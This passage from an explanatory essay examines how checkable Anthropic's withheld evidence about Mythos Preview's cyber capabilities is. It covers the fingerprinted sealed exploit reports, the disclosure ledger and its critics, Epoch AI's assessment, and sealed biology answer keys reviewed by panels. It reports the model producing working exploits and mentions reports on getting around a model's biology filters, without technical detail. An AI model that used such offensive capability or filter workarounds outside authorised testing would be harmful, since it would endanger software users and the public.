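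Outsiders couldn't check most of the evidence. Carlini and colleagues explained that it would be irresponsible to describe the flaws because more than 99% of them had not been fixed. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quotes a sceptic who thought the announcement "smells overhyped". The sceptic accepted some of the results, but complained that people couldn't evaluate the model themselves and that it wasn't clear what part humans had played.

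Anthropic published some evidence that was safe to release. In a test on flaws that Mozilla had already fixed in its Firefox browser, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had produced two in several hundred attempts. But in a few other tests, Carlini and colleagues saw Mythos Preview refer to published accounts of old flaws. Newly discovered flaws have no published accounts to draw on, but they are the most dangerous to publish.

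For some of these, Anthropic published commitments. Carlini and colleagues printed 15 fingerprints of withheld reports and exploits, and promised to replace each one with the document no later than 135 days after reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers. The deadline for any flaw reported on the day of the announcement was 20 August. In mid-July the post still showed all 15 fingerprints and no documents. It is unclear whether Anthropic has released the documents since.

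In May, Anthropic launched a public dashboard that includes the ledger, and it has provided much more evidence. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records the early figures, and the later ones come from Anthropic (2026).

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Open-source projects affected | 281 | 680 |
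| Flaws known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |

By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 94.2% of them as real. This is good evidence that Anthropic's models find large numbers of genuine flaws, though the firms work for Anthropic. The rate may not hold for the other findings. Anthropic sent 3,225 reports to maintainers without this check, and most of the 37,966 possible flaws on its list were still unreviewed. The figures also combine several Claude models, so they don't show how much Mythos Preview contributed.

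At least one of the 15 sealed findings seems to have become public in another way. Carlini and colleagues had described a flaw in software that keeps cloud customers' programs apart, without naming the product. The ledger now lists a flaw that fits that description in Firecracker, which is made by Amazon's cloud business, AWS. AWS (2026) released a fix, thanked Anthropic for reporting the flaw, and said it affected only an optional setting, which is off by default, and none of AWS's own services. If this is the same flaw, readers now know it was real but less alarming than they might have assumed in April.

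The match is an inference, though. The ledger uses longer fingerprints than the April post and computes them from documents in a standard format, so an outsider can't compare the two sets. Only the original file would prove that Anthropic had sealed this particular flaw. AWS's confirmation is more useful than that proof for most purposes, because a fingerprint can't show that a flaw exists.

Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, criticised the scheme in June in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*. About three weeks after the launch, the ledger contained details of only 27 fixed flaws and omitted the one Anthropic had publicised most, a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. Ten undisclosed findings had passed the company's 90-day deadline. Garrity also found the deadline confusing, because Anthropic promises in its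 policy to release details after 90 days or when a fix comes out, whichever is sooner, but states elsewhere in the policy that it will generally wait 45 days after a fix. Anthropic has since added the FreeBSD flaw and many others.

That flaw also led to a dispute that no fingerprint could have resolved. flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* questioned whether Mythos Preview had found the flaw, since FreeBSD's notice credited Carlini "using Claude" and an earlier Claude model had also been finding flaws. An update to the post says Carlini confirmed by email that he had used Mythos Preview. Anthropic's list of each sealed file's contents includes the project, a description of the flaw, the severity ratings and the steps for reproducing it, but not the model's version, the prompts, the cost or the help that people gave. The sceptics wanted these missing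 details, and Anthropic could seal them along with the rest.

### What Epoch AI could conclude

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) assessed the model without using any sealed files. It considered the model's ability to exploit a known flaw separately from its ability to find a new one.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend in exploitation, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. It put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 two or three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equal, partly because they had seen scores for an early version of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one Anthropic released to its partners.

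The public record of flaws could not show how much better Mythos Preview was than older models at finding them. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had already used several AI tools on their code. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw there and raised four false alarms.

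Opening the 15 files would not have answered Epoch AI's question either, because they could show that the model had found impressive flaws but not what an older model would have found with the same budget. To learn that, Anthropic would have to run both models on the same software with the same budget and let an outsider count the results. The best independent evidence came from testers with access to the model. The British AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model was a step up from earlier ones and significantly better at multi-step simulated attacks.

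### Hazards without a patch date

Even for software, some danger remains after a fix is released, because the fix shows attackers where the flaw was and they can attack anyone who hasn't installed it. That is a good reason to wait some weeks before publishing the details. But the wait has a natural end, and a developer can name the date in advance.

A few biological findings can be published once the weakness they expose is fixed. Microsoft's team kept quiet about a weakness it had found in DNA screening software until most sellers had the fix. A developer could likewise seal a report on a way around its model's biology filters and publish it after fixing the filters.

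An answer key on pandemic viruses is different from one on software flaws because nobody can send out an update that makes people immune. A vaccine might reduce the hazard, but it could take years to develop and longer to reach most of the world, and it would protect against only some of the viruses in the key. A developer that promised to publish the key "once it is safe" might therefore never have to publish it, in which case critics could never check it against its fingerprint.

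The developer could instead set a deadline for showing the file to a review panel, say 90 days after the test. The panel would confirm that the file matched its fingerprint, judge the contents and publish its verdict, but the answer key would stay sealed. A public ledger could list every sealed test by date and general subject, and show which ones a panel had opened. Critics would then notice if a developer kept missing its deadlines.
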